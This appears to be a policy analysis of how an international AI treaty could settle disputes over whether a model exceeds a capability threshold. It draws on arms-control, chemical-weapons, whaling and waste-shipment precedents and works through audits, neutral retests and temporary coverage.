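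If the body retests every model near the threshold, a dishonest developer would declare a score far below it and hope the lottery does not select its model for an audit. But a competent audit should expose this lie more often than a smaller one, because the declared score is further from the true one.

Audits will also lead to accusations against honest developers. If two of the 40 declarations in a year are false, and an audit wrongly contradicts an honest declaration 5% of the time, the 20% sample would produce an average of 0.32 correct accusations a year and 0.38 wrong ones. More than half of all accusations would be mistaken. With penalties this large, one audit can't be enough to convict a developer. The treaty needs the outside panel, and it should distinguish an unregistered run, which is hard to explain innocently, from a score that came out higher in the audit.

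### What the division costs

Larch's case takes about three months if the panel needs two weeks. The home institute tests for 30 days, the auditors for another 30, and the company has 21 days to respond. For the last two of those months, customers are using a model that should have been covered. By the time of the final ruling, a newer model would often have taken the lead.

The lottery that selects models for audit should be held after the home institute has finished its official test. Running the test and the audit at the same time would save a month, but the institute would then know which models the auditors were checking and could test only those carefully. The exception should be models whose weights the developer plans to publish, which need an audit before release.

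Sharing the powers also makes it easier to avoid blame. If criminals used Larch to shut down a port, the company could truthfully say that a government had tested it, the institute that it had used the test everyone voted for, and the international body that the lottery hadn't picked Larch. The treaty could reduce this problem by making each body sign a specific statement, such as "we raised the token budget until the score stopped rising", so that investigators could tell whose statement was wrong. The EU has less of this problem with the most advanced models because the AI Office supervises them directly, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

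The most serious cost is that a chain of bodies depends on its weakest member. A dangerous model comes under control only if somebody reports it, the test reveals the danger, the ruling is right and the home state enforces it. If each step works 90% of the time, all four work

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds of the time. If reporting works only half the time, the whole chain can't do better than 50%, even with perfect testers. Reporting is the likeliest weak point, since the other bodies can't test a model they have never heard of. Lawfare makes a similar point about the EU, where the power to demand information is the foundation for the rest.

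The best way to strengthen reporting, the weakest step, is to add a second way of finding models that developers fail to report. If whistleblowers or intelligence services exposed half of those models, reporting would work 75% of the time. The whole process would then work about 55% of the time, which is more than perfect testing, ruling and enforcement could achieve without this second source. Baker and colleagues propose similar backups for verification in general, with six largely independent layers that could each, in principle, verify compliance alone. They treat finding unreported computing as a separate problem from checking what states declare.

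Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action where the verification technology could itself shut down a state's computing. This protects states from abuse, but each extra approval makes it more likely that a justified action will be blocked. If two governments must both agree to restrict a dangerous model, and each independently agrees 90% of the time, about one justified restriction in five will not happen.

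## Past disputes over whether a treaty covered an item

When two governments must agree before a treaty applies to something, either can prevent this by refusing. The United States and the Soviet Union argued in the 1970s over whether a treaty covered a bomber, and the United States and Russia argued in the 2010s over a missile. Treaties on chemical weapons, whaling and waste provide other ways to settle these disputes, such as an inspection, a vote, a court ruling or a rule that applies when governments disagree.

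### The Backfire bomber

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two countries had agreed that each could have at most 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, so every bomber that counted as "heavy" left room for one fewer missile launcher. It was difficult to decide whether the Tu-22M, a new Soviet bomber that NATO called the Backfire, counted as heavy.

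SALT II defined heavy bombers mostly by name. The State Department's *1979 SALT II* (1979) lists the American B-52 and B-1 and two Soviet types, and adds future types that could do a heavy bomber's job in a "similar or superior" manner. A joint commission would agree on the criteria for future types. The Backfire was already flying but wasn't on the list, and nobody had authority to rule on whether it counted.

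American analysts had to estimate the Backfire bomber's range by measuring satellite photographs, working out how much fuel the aircraft could hold, and making assumptions about its engines and flight path. In 1976 the CIA and the State Department put the range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles and the Air Force put it at 5,400, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. The actual range, known only after the Cold War, was about 3,700, so the Air Force's estimate was 46% too high. A naval intelligence officer wrote at the time that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

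Institutional interests may have widened the gap. Bill Sweetman, an aviation journalist, and a colleague estimated the Backfire bomber's fuel load from one grainy photograph and came within 8% of the real figure. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which was analysing the bomber for the CIA, told Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers. The story is second-hand, but the Air Force did want the Backfire treated as a threat to America.

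A better estimate of the Backfire bomber's range probably wouldn't have ended the dispute over whether to count it. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) reports that by early 1975 the American agencies agreed that the Backfire had at least a marginal ability to reach the United States without refuelling, but disagreed about whether that was enough. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to count the bomber because it could make the trip. The State Department and the arms control agency thought that the Soviet Union had built it for use in Europe and at sea, and was deploying it accordingly. American officials also left refuelling out of their first estimates because their own bombers relied heavily on tanker aircraft, which they didn't want included in the talks.

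Both governments had other interests at stake. If the Backfire counted, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap other weapons to stay under the ceiling, and it would have demanded that American aircraft based in Europe count too. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, cared far more about keeping American cruise missiles than about counting the Backfire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had also given two American administrations his word that the Backfire wasn't a heavy bomber. In January 1976 he rejected an offer to exempt the 120 already built and count only later ones.

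The two sides settled on a written assurance outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a statement, printed in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In it, the Soviet Union called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and promised not to give it the ability to strike the United States, including through in-flight refuelling, or to build it any faster. Carter asked whether the current rate was 30 aircraft a year. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko refused to answer, and Brezhnev confirmed the number the next day after further argument. Two months later the White House wrote that any significant upgrade of the bomber's range or payload would break the promise, and the Soviet government replied that it wasn't bound by American interpretations.

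The Senate never approved SALT II, because Carter asked it to delay the debate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that both governments still said they would observe it. American photo analysts later estimated that the Soviets produced Backfire bombers at a rate of 30.5 a year between July 1982 and July 1983, almost exactly the rate they had promised.

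Croker correctly predicted that the United States, having once conceded that the Backfire wasn't a heavy bomber, would find it very hard to reverse the position. In the START treaty of 1991, the two countries left the Backfire out again, in return for a Soviet declaration that capped the force at 300 air force and 200 naval Backfires. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the declaration was politically but not legally binding, so a breach would have justified only a political response. The assurances limited refuelling and numbers, which mattered most to American security, but they didn't settle the definition of a heavy bomber.

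### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Article VII defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles (NTI, *INF Treaty Text*, 1987). A new ballistic missile's range was the furthest its owner had flown it in tests. A cruise missile's range was the furthest it could fly in its standard design "until fuel exhaustion", even if no one had flown it that far. The cruise missile rule is harder to evade, but an outsider can't check it by watching ordinary tests.

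In 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied it. The only forum for the dispute was the treaty's Special Verification Commission, a meeting of the parties with no independent judge. It met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). The right to inspect sites under the treaty had expired in 2001, so American officials couldn't examine the missile at its base.

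The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was partly about an exception in the INF Treaty that let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, said in November 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test would look legal by itself, but together they would show that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of banned range.

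Russia answered that the missile had flown "less than 480 km" in a maximum-range test in September 2017. Even if this was true, the figure proved little, because a short flight shows only that a missile can go at least that far. To confirm that this was its maximum range, someone would have had to check that the crew had filled the tank and that the missile was the standard model. American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but they didn't publish the evidence for the range, so other countries had to take much of the accusation on trust.

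A joint measurement might have helped. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged Russia to prove its claim and suggested that officials use the commission to work out how. In January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it couldn't fly to a banned range if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania couldn't fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers, but American and NATO officials declined to attend. Their decision was reasonable, since the missile's range couldn't be determined from its canister, but they could have named conditions under which they would have trusted a flight test.

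Russia also claimed that the United States was breaking the treaty with its armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up through aerodynamic lift. That definition fits a drone quite well, although the drafters in 1987 probably hadn't imagined a weapon that returns and lands. Russia first raised the issue in 2001, according to Stefanovich (2020), long before the dispute over the 9M729. The commission never resolved that question either.

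The United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019, and it ended six months later. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (October 2025) quoted Ukrainian officials as saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Fragments from that strike carried the 9M729 marking, which analysts considered consistent with the missile but not definitive, according to the Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times*. If the distance is right, it supports the American accusation that the 9M729 violated the treaty, though Russia could have modified the missile since 2019.

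### Inspections on demand under the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a procedure that the INF Treaty lacked. Members need one because whether the convention covers a chemical depends on what the chemical is for. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and holds types and quantities that fit that use. A member may therefore keep chlorine to purify water but not to fill bombs.

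Article IX sets out what a suspicious state can do:

1. It can ask the other state directly, which must answer within 10 days.
2. It can ask the Executive Council, 41 member states that oversee the treaty, to obtain an explanation. The Council passes on the request within 24 hours, and the other state again has 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts.
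3. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of all the members.
4. It can request a challenge inspection of any place on the other state's territory. The treaty encourages consultation first but doesn't require it.

The accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Council can stop one only within 12 hours, by a vote of three quarters of its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the accused state agrees. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

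States have used the early steps of the Chemical Weapons Convention's process for resolving compliance concerns. In October 2021, 45 countries, including Britain, put questions to Russia under Article IX about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own. But no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has repeatedly accused both Syria and Russia of keeping undeclared chemical weapons programmes.

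No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the usual explanation is political. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and can expect a retaliatory request to inspect its own laboratories. A guilty state also has more than four days to move the evidence, and if the inspectors then found nothing, it could claim to have been cleared. States have had less confrontational options too, since after an attack they can ask the OPCW to investigate or to send technical help, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. Every year without a challenge inspection probably makes the first one look more hostile. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

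Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention settled another coverage dispute by voting. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic aerosol, which killed more than 120 hostages. For years afterwards states disagreed about whether the treaty's exemption for law enforcement covered such chemicals. In December 2021 they decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using them as aerosols is not a permitted form of law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision. The vote gave members a common reading of the treaty, but it came 19 years after the siege and couldn't make Russia accept that reading.

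### Japan's whaling permits

Australia won a case against Japan at the International Court of Justice over whether Japan's Antarctic whaling was exempt from the whaling convention's catch limits. The International Whaling Commission had set all commercial limits at zero from the mid-1980s. But Article VIII of the convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits it "thinks fit", and exempts this killing from the convention's other rules. Japan issued such permits for JARPA II, a programme begun in 2005 under which it planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year.

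Australia and Japan had both accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice before their whaling dispute, so Japan couldn't stop the case by refusing to take part, although it argued that the dispute fell outside that jurisdiction. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court held that whether a country's hunt is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". A government may decide how many permits to issue, but its description of the programme doesn't settle whether the treaty's research exemption applies.

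The Court then set out how closely it would review Japan's decision. It asked first whether the programme involved scientific research at all, and then whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research, which depended on whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The test was objective, so Japan's sincerity didn't matter. The Court declined to decide whether the research was good science or whether Japan's aims were worthwhile. Japan had at first argued that the Court should step in only if a decision was arbitrary or in bad faith, but during the hearings its lawyers accepted that a decision had to be objectively reasonable.

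JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second, largely on the evidence of Japan's own documents. Its minke target was about double the previous programme's, and Japan couldn't adequately explain the increase. Japan had not seriously studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. It caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks over the first seven seasons, and only 103 minkes in 2012–13, but it kept the same targets and claimed the research was still on track. By then it had killed about 3,600 minkes but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on them.

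The judges ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits fell outside the exemption, and ordered Japan to revoke them. Judge Hisashi Owada of Japan dissented, arguing that the Court should have asked only whether Japan's reasoning was coherent and had respectable scientific support, and that the majority had instead assessed the science itself. His concern is fair, because an objective test gives judges some room to reopen technical choices, but a test of sincerity alone would have let almost any government exempt itself.

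Japan complied with the ruling and stopped JARPA II. But the ruling came almost four years after Australia applied to the Court, when the programme had already run for nine seasons. In 2015 Japan withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction for disputes over marine life and started a new, smaller Antarctic programme. In 2019 it left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, as Australia had wanted.

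### When two authorities can't agree about waste

European law on waste shipments sets default rules for when two countries disagree over how to classify a shipment, so nobody has to determine which country is right. For example, when a used machine crosses a border inside the EU, the sending country may call it second-hand goods while the receiving country calls it waste. Under Article 28 of the 2006 waste shipment regulation, if the two authorities can't agree, they must treat it as waste. Under the same article, the stricter list applies if they can't agree on whether the material belongs on the list with lighter controls, and the rules for disposal apply if they can't agree on whether the receiving plant will recycle it or dispose of it. A newer regulation, which has largely applied since May 2026, keeps this approach.

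The default applies only to the rules on shipment, and the companies involved can still go to court. A mistake therefore means some paperwork and delay for the exporter, which is tolerable for a load of scrap. An authority that wants the lighter rules also gains nothing by stalling, because it has to persuade the other authority.

The Basel Convention of 1989, which governs the international movement of hazardous waste, has to work between countries that share no court or regulator. It lists hazardous wastes in its annexes and adds anything that the law of the exporting, importing or transit country defines as hazardous. Countries report these extra definitions to the convention's secretariat. When only one side considers a waste hazardous, Article 6(5) shifts some of the duties to that side. For instance, if only the importing country does, the importer and the importing country take on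 the notification duties that normally fall on the exporter and the exporting country.

Each country can therefore bring a shipment under the convention even if the other disagrees, but it then has to do more of the work. This is weaker protection than the European default, because an importing country with few inspectors gets little help applying the rules it asked for, but it is easier for sovereign states to accept.

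Neither rule helps if an owner denies that its property is waste. On 31 December 2005 France sent the retired aircraft carrier *Clemenceau* to India for scrapping, with a large amount of asbestos on board. The French government argued that the ship was military equipment, not waste. In February 2006 France's highest administrative court found serious reason to doubt this and suspended the export, and President Jacques Chirac ordered the ship home. A country's own judges can thus correct its reading of a treaty faster than any foreign government can, provided that they are independent of the ministry that made that reading.

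### Why some disputes ended and others didn't

| Dispute | Who could settle it | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Only the two governments together | Range estimates from satellite photographs | Left outside the treaty, with written limits |
| 9M729 missile | Only the parties together | American intelligence against a Russian test figure | Never settled, and the treaty ended |
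| Anaesthetic aerosols | The chemical treaty's members, by vote | The treaty's text and purpose | Not exempt, over Russia's objection |
| Japan's whaling | The International Court of Justice | Japan's research plans and catch records | Not exempt, and Japan stopped the programme |
| EU waste shipments | Either authority, by not agreeing | The goods and their papers | Treated as waste unless a court disagrees |

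The quality of the evidence doesn't explain why some disputes were settled and others weren't. American estimates of the Backfire's range varied by more than half, yet the two governments reached a deal. The 9M729 dispute was narrower, about whether the missile's range was above or below 500 kilometres, but it ended without a deal. Measurement helped with the nuclear yield limit, but only after both countries had agreed to measure each other's explosions.

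In the whaling and waste cases, a judge or a default rule decided the matter without the losing side's agreement. The disputes over the Backfire bomber and the 9M729 missile had neither, so any settlement depended on what else the two governments wanted. In 1979 the United States wanted to keep its cruise missiles and the Soviet Union wanted its promise respected, and each could concede something. By 2019 the United States would accept only the destruction of the 9M729, and Russia would not admit that the treaty required it.

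A court would not necessarily have saved the INF Treaty. States hand over decisions about whales and scrap partly because they can accept losing, and Japan narrowed the Court's jurisdiction over it as soon as it had lost a case it cared about. The waste rule is harder to escape, because a government that refuses to agree triggers the stricter treatment. But that rule works inside a union whose members already accept common courts, and no nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow has contained a similar rule.

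## Settling a dispute over a foreign AI model

The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union a commission for discussing disputes but no way to settle them if the two sides could not agree. An AI treaty could set the procedure before the first dispute. It would specify how a state can contest another state's ruling that a model is exempt, how long each step may take, and what the developer's home state loses by refusing to cooperate.

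### From a question to a court

| Step | Who may trigger it | Time limit | If the home state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Any member state | 5 days | The case moves on, and the model counts as covered meanwhile |
| Exchange of test records | The challenging state, after handing over its own | 7 days | Each missing run counts as a score above the threshold |
| Neutral or joint retest | Either state | 30 days | The treaty covers the model |
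| Expert panel | Either state | 14 days | The panel rules on the evidence it has |
| Political vote | Any council member | 7 days | The vote goes ahead without the two states in dispute |
| Tribunal | Either state | 6 months | The tribunal rules anyway, and the panel's ruling applies until then |

The model's home state has to help with the clarification, the records and usually the retest, so the treaty needs a rule that leaves the state worse off if it refuses than if it cooperates. The INF Treaty had no such rule.

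In a request for clarification, the challenging state would ask which weights, harness and token budget the exemption was based on. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it would hand over its own test records so that the home state could try to reproduce the results. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audit trails that are difficult to falsify as a possible verification tool. If both testers kept such trails, neither could secretly delete an unfavorable test run once the dispute began.

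In a joint retest, both teams work side by side but may end up signing different scores. A neutral retest, run by an institute drawn by lot from a third country, produces one score but needs a site that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that all parties believe are secure enough not to leak what runs there, and list these among the mechanisms whose development must start early. Lawfare suggests that a treaty between the United States and China use a proof that reveals only the result. This would expose a made-up score but wouldn't settle a disagreement about how to score the test.

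The expert panel would handle questions that more testing can't answer, such as whether exploiting a bug counts as success, or whether the challenging state could use a harness that came out after the exemption. The council would vote only on whether to overturn the panel. The tribunal would only interpret the treaty and decide whether everyone followed the procedure, because reviewing the scores again would repeat the panel's work more slowly. Australia waited almost four years for its whaling judgment, so a six-month limit is realistic only if the judges are already in office.

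Without the tribunal, the steps take up to 63 days, which is longer than the median leading model stays at the top.

### What draft AI treaties provide

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed dispute clause. Under Article XI, any member can raise a concern about an "ambiguous situation" or a possible breach by notifying the other state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

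If the explanation does not resolve the dispute, the complaining state can ask the Council to help settle it. The Council can have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state in breach give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which under Article XII can include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

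The complaining state can also ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. The inspected state must open the site within 24 hours, and it can face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the United States or China could use its veto on the Council to block an inspection of its own companies or a finding against itself. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the accuser and the accused can't vote on whether to stop an inspection. If the same rule applied here, nobody could vote in a dispute between the United States and China.

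The draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps the deadlines, but its council approves inspections by majority. In both drafts the inspected state must also approve the inspectors. A government could stall by rejecting every proposed inspector, although the technical staff are supposed to keep lists of approved people, which should make stalling harder. Inspections are also better suited to finding hidden chips than to measuring a model's abilities, which takes weeks.

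Neither draft creates a panel of outside experts or a court. Scher and colleagues modelled their clause partly on an article of the Chemical Weapons Convention that encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but they left the court out. In their commentary, they suggest that the Council could escalate its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

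Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting alone. This aim makes sense when one state fears that another is building a superintelligence. A dispute over a borderline test score needs milder remedies, because few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over such a small difference.

A state that loses a dispute could also leave the treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable. As written, this is a strong deterrent, but the United States or China would probably leave and keep its chips.

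Other plans give less detail on the steps and more on courts. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, includes a tribunal in a phase meant to build international institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* also provides for adjudication. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes new communication channels between states and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations. A tribunal would settle disputes more easily under a compute cap, because FLOP counts are easier to check than test scores.

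### One dispute under three rules

Suppose the treaty covers models that score 50 or more. Canada's institute gives a Canadian company's model 46 and exempts it. Brazil's institute tests the same weights once and gets 55. Each score has a standard error of 4 points. To see whether the two scores really conflict, divide the gap by its own standard error:

z = (55 − 46) / √(4² + 4²) ≈ 1.6

Statisticians usually want a z-score of about 2 before calling a gap decisive. Two honest teams testing the same model would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time, so the gap doesn't prove that either team made a mistake.

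The average of the two scores is 50.5, with a standard error of 4/√2, or about 2.8. If both tests are unbiased and nobody has other evidence about the model, the chance that its true score is above 50 is

Φ((50.5 − 50) / 2.8) ≈ 0.57

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The verdict depends almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
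|---|---|---|
| The home state's verdict stands | Not covered | 57% |
| Disagreement means coverage | Covered | 43% |
| A neutral team's single run decides | 54% chance of coverage | 30% |
| The average of 16 neutral runs decides | 57% chance of coverage | 11% |

If Canada's verdict stands, Brazil's evidence has no effect and home states have no reason to test harder. Treating every disputed model as covered by the treaty is quick, and that approach works for waste shipments, but with AI models one lucky run by a rival could restrict a harmless model for good. A neutral retest is better than either option if the team runs the test often enough. At $20,400 a run, 16 runs would cost about $326,000, which is cheap for a dispute of this size.

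The treaty must also specify how the neutral score combines with the earlier ones. A neutral score of 49.5 would bring the model under the treaty if the panel averaged all three single-run scores, but would leave it exempt if only the neutral score counted. Using the neutral score alone is simpler, and it gives neither government a reason to push its own first score up or down.

These figures assume that both institutes used equally good set-ups, which is often false. In the 2024 pilot, the British and American reading scores differed by 9.4 points, mostly because of prompting, and that is about the same as the gap between Brazil and Canada here. If the panel finds that Canada's team cut the model off too early and discards its score, Brazil's 55 alone implies an 89% chance that the true score is above 50. If the panel instead finds that Brazil counted cheating as success and discards the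 55, Canada's 46 alone implies a 16% chance. Reading the transcripts can therefore change the answer far more than running the test again.

Selective reporting could also explain the gap. If the true score were 50.5 and each institute ran the test five times, with one reporting its lowest score and the other its highest, the reported scores would be about 46 and 55 on average. The neutral team should therefore start by asking both sides for the results of every run.

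### The model's status during the dispute

Somebody has to decide whether the company may release the model while all this goes on. Let p be the chance that the model belongs under the treaty. Let M be the harm that temporary coverage would prevent if it does, and F the cost of temporary coverage if it doesn't. Leaving the model free has an expected cost of p × M, and covering it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The treaty should cover the model for now when

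p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a covered model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a model should be covered for now when the chance that it falls under the treaty is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. For the Canadian model, that chance is 57%. It would be covered for now even if the panel threw out Brazil's test, because Canada's own score still leaves a 16% chance. For its exemption to survive a challenge, a home state would need a single-run score below about 45, or an average below about 48.7 over 16 runs.

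The factor of nine is a guess, but the answer in this case doesn't depend much on it. At 57%, temporary coverage is worthwhile if M is more than about three quarters of F. At 16%, M has to be more than 5.3 times F, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether it is.

They would also disagree for selfish reasons. Canada would bear most of F, through its company's lost sales, while every country would share M. In each dispute, the home state would argue for a high bar and the challenging state for a low one. Negotiators should set the bar in the treaty as a figure, such as 10%, before they know whose companies it will affect.

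F also depends on which duties apply. Guarding the weights, reporting incidents and limiting the model to known customers would cost a company much less than withdrawing it, and would still prevent much of the harm. F rises after release, when hospitals and banks may rely on the model. If withdrawing the model costs three times as much as delaying its release, M is three times F instead of nine, and the bar rises to 25%. Other states should therefore have a chance to challenge an exemption before the release.

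Scher and colleagues' draft is much stricter. If the technical body can't be confident that AI hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the hardware must be switched off. A state that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it until the technical body agrees it can resume. These clauses suit a treaty meant to stop progress in AI, but one meant to let most models reach the market needs to require significant evidence of a violation before stopping a model.

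### Abuse of challenges

A government could use temporary coverage against a rival by challenging an exemption, which would restrict the rival's best model for nine weeks whether or not the government believed the model was dangerous. One lucky test run could be enough to support a challenge, so the challenging state should register its runs in advance, as other testers would.

The treaty also needs a quota on challenges to models. The limit of 20 inspections a year in Scher and colleagues' draft would be far too high here. If five American developers each needed five verdicts a year, 20 challenges could delay 20 of the 25. Three challenges a year for each state might be enough, although a state would probably use all three on a rival's flagship models.

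Punishing states for failed challenges is difficult because even an honest state could lose most of them. With a 10% bar, the treaty deliberately accepts nine false alarms to catch one dangerous model. A state that was right one time in ten would still have a 35% chance of losing its first ten challenges, so a long run of failures is weak evidence of bad faith. A fee that covered the retest wouldn't deter a rich rival and might stop a poor country with a genuine concern.

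Lifting the restrictions on honest developers early would help more. Suppose the home institute scored the model at 45 and the challenging state scored it at 51. If four neutral runs then averaged 45, the average of all six runs would be 46, and the chance that the model belonged under the treaty would fall below 1%. The neutral team could lift the restrictions that day, without waiting for the panel.

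### Who has to prove what

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the difficulties of checking AI agreements. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so a home state that had to prove its model was harmless could never win. A challenging state that had to prove danger without access to the weights would rarely win against a closed model.

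The treaty could split the burden of proof between the two states. The challenging state would first have to produce a transcript of the model doing something dangerous under the treaty. The home state would then have to explain the transcript, for example by showing that the answer had leaked into the training data or that the transcript came from a different model. If neither side convinced the panel after the retest, the panel would apply the 10% bar. That would favour finding that the treaty covers the model and give the home state a reason to pay for more runs.

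Scher and colleagues shift the burden further for training runs. Their draft treats unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits as aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This is reasonable for a compute limit, since a developer knows how much compute it has used, but it would be unfair for a limit on test scores, because an honest developer can't know in advance what another country's testers will get the model to do.

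### Models that change during the dispute

If each developer releases two new models and three significant updates a year, a new version arrives about every 73 days. If releases come at random, the chance of at least one during a 63-day dispute is

1 − e^(−63/73) ≈ 0.58

The panel could then spend weeks ruling on a model that nobody uses any more. A developer could exploit this by withdrawing the disputed version and releasing a nearly identical one, forcing the challenge to start again.

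The panel should rule on the version whose hash the home state registered, and the temporary restrictions should carry over to any model trained further from the same base model. The developer could get the restrictions lifted from a new version by having the neutral team test it, which would take less time than a new dispute because the team would already know the tasks and the harness. Restricting every change would be harmful, since some updates fix security flaws. Under Scher and colleagues' rule for training runs, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance and the developer reports each one when it makes it. A similar list could cover security repairs during a dispute.

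A new test harness is harder to deal with, because it can raise a model's score without changing the model's hash. If a better harness appears during the dispute, the neutral team should use it to judge whether the model is dangerous, even though the home state could fairly object that its own institute had no chance to use it. If the dispute is about whether the home state reported its results honestly, the team should use the old harness.

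### Weights that nobody can recall

The home state can't block a retest of an open-weight model, but a ruling after publication comes too late to recall the weights. Publication therefore needs a much lower bar. Suppose a closed model does its harm only during the two months of the dispute, while a published one keeps doing it for two years, until defences catch up. M is then 12 times larger, or 108 times F if it was nine times F before, and the bar falls to

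F / (F + 108F) ≈ 0.9%

A developer with only one run supporting its exemption would need a score of about 40 or lower to publish while a challenge was pending. This assumes that no comparable open model would be released in the meantime. If one would be released within six months anyway, M is three times larger rather than 12 times larger, and the threshold is about 3.6%.

For models already in circulation, the treaty can only restrict what people do next. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more compute than their limit, many of them with published weights. They accept that states can't stop people from using these models, so their proposal instead bans further training of them above 10²³ FLOP. The same approach would suit an open model that loses its exemption. States could order hosting sites to remove it, ban large-scale further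 training, and warn the hospitals and software companies most at risk.

It would be better to hear challenges before publication. A treaty could make developers wait two weeks after an exemption before releasing the weights, and keep the weights closed if another state files a challenge with a transcript in that time. Two weeks is a short delay for researchers and small companies that depend on open models, but a rival's institute could find a dangerous ability in that time only if it already had access to the model.
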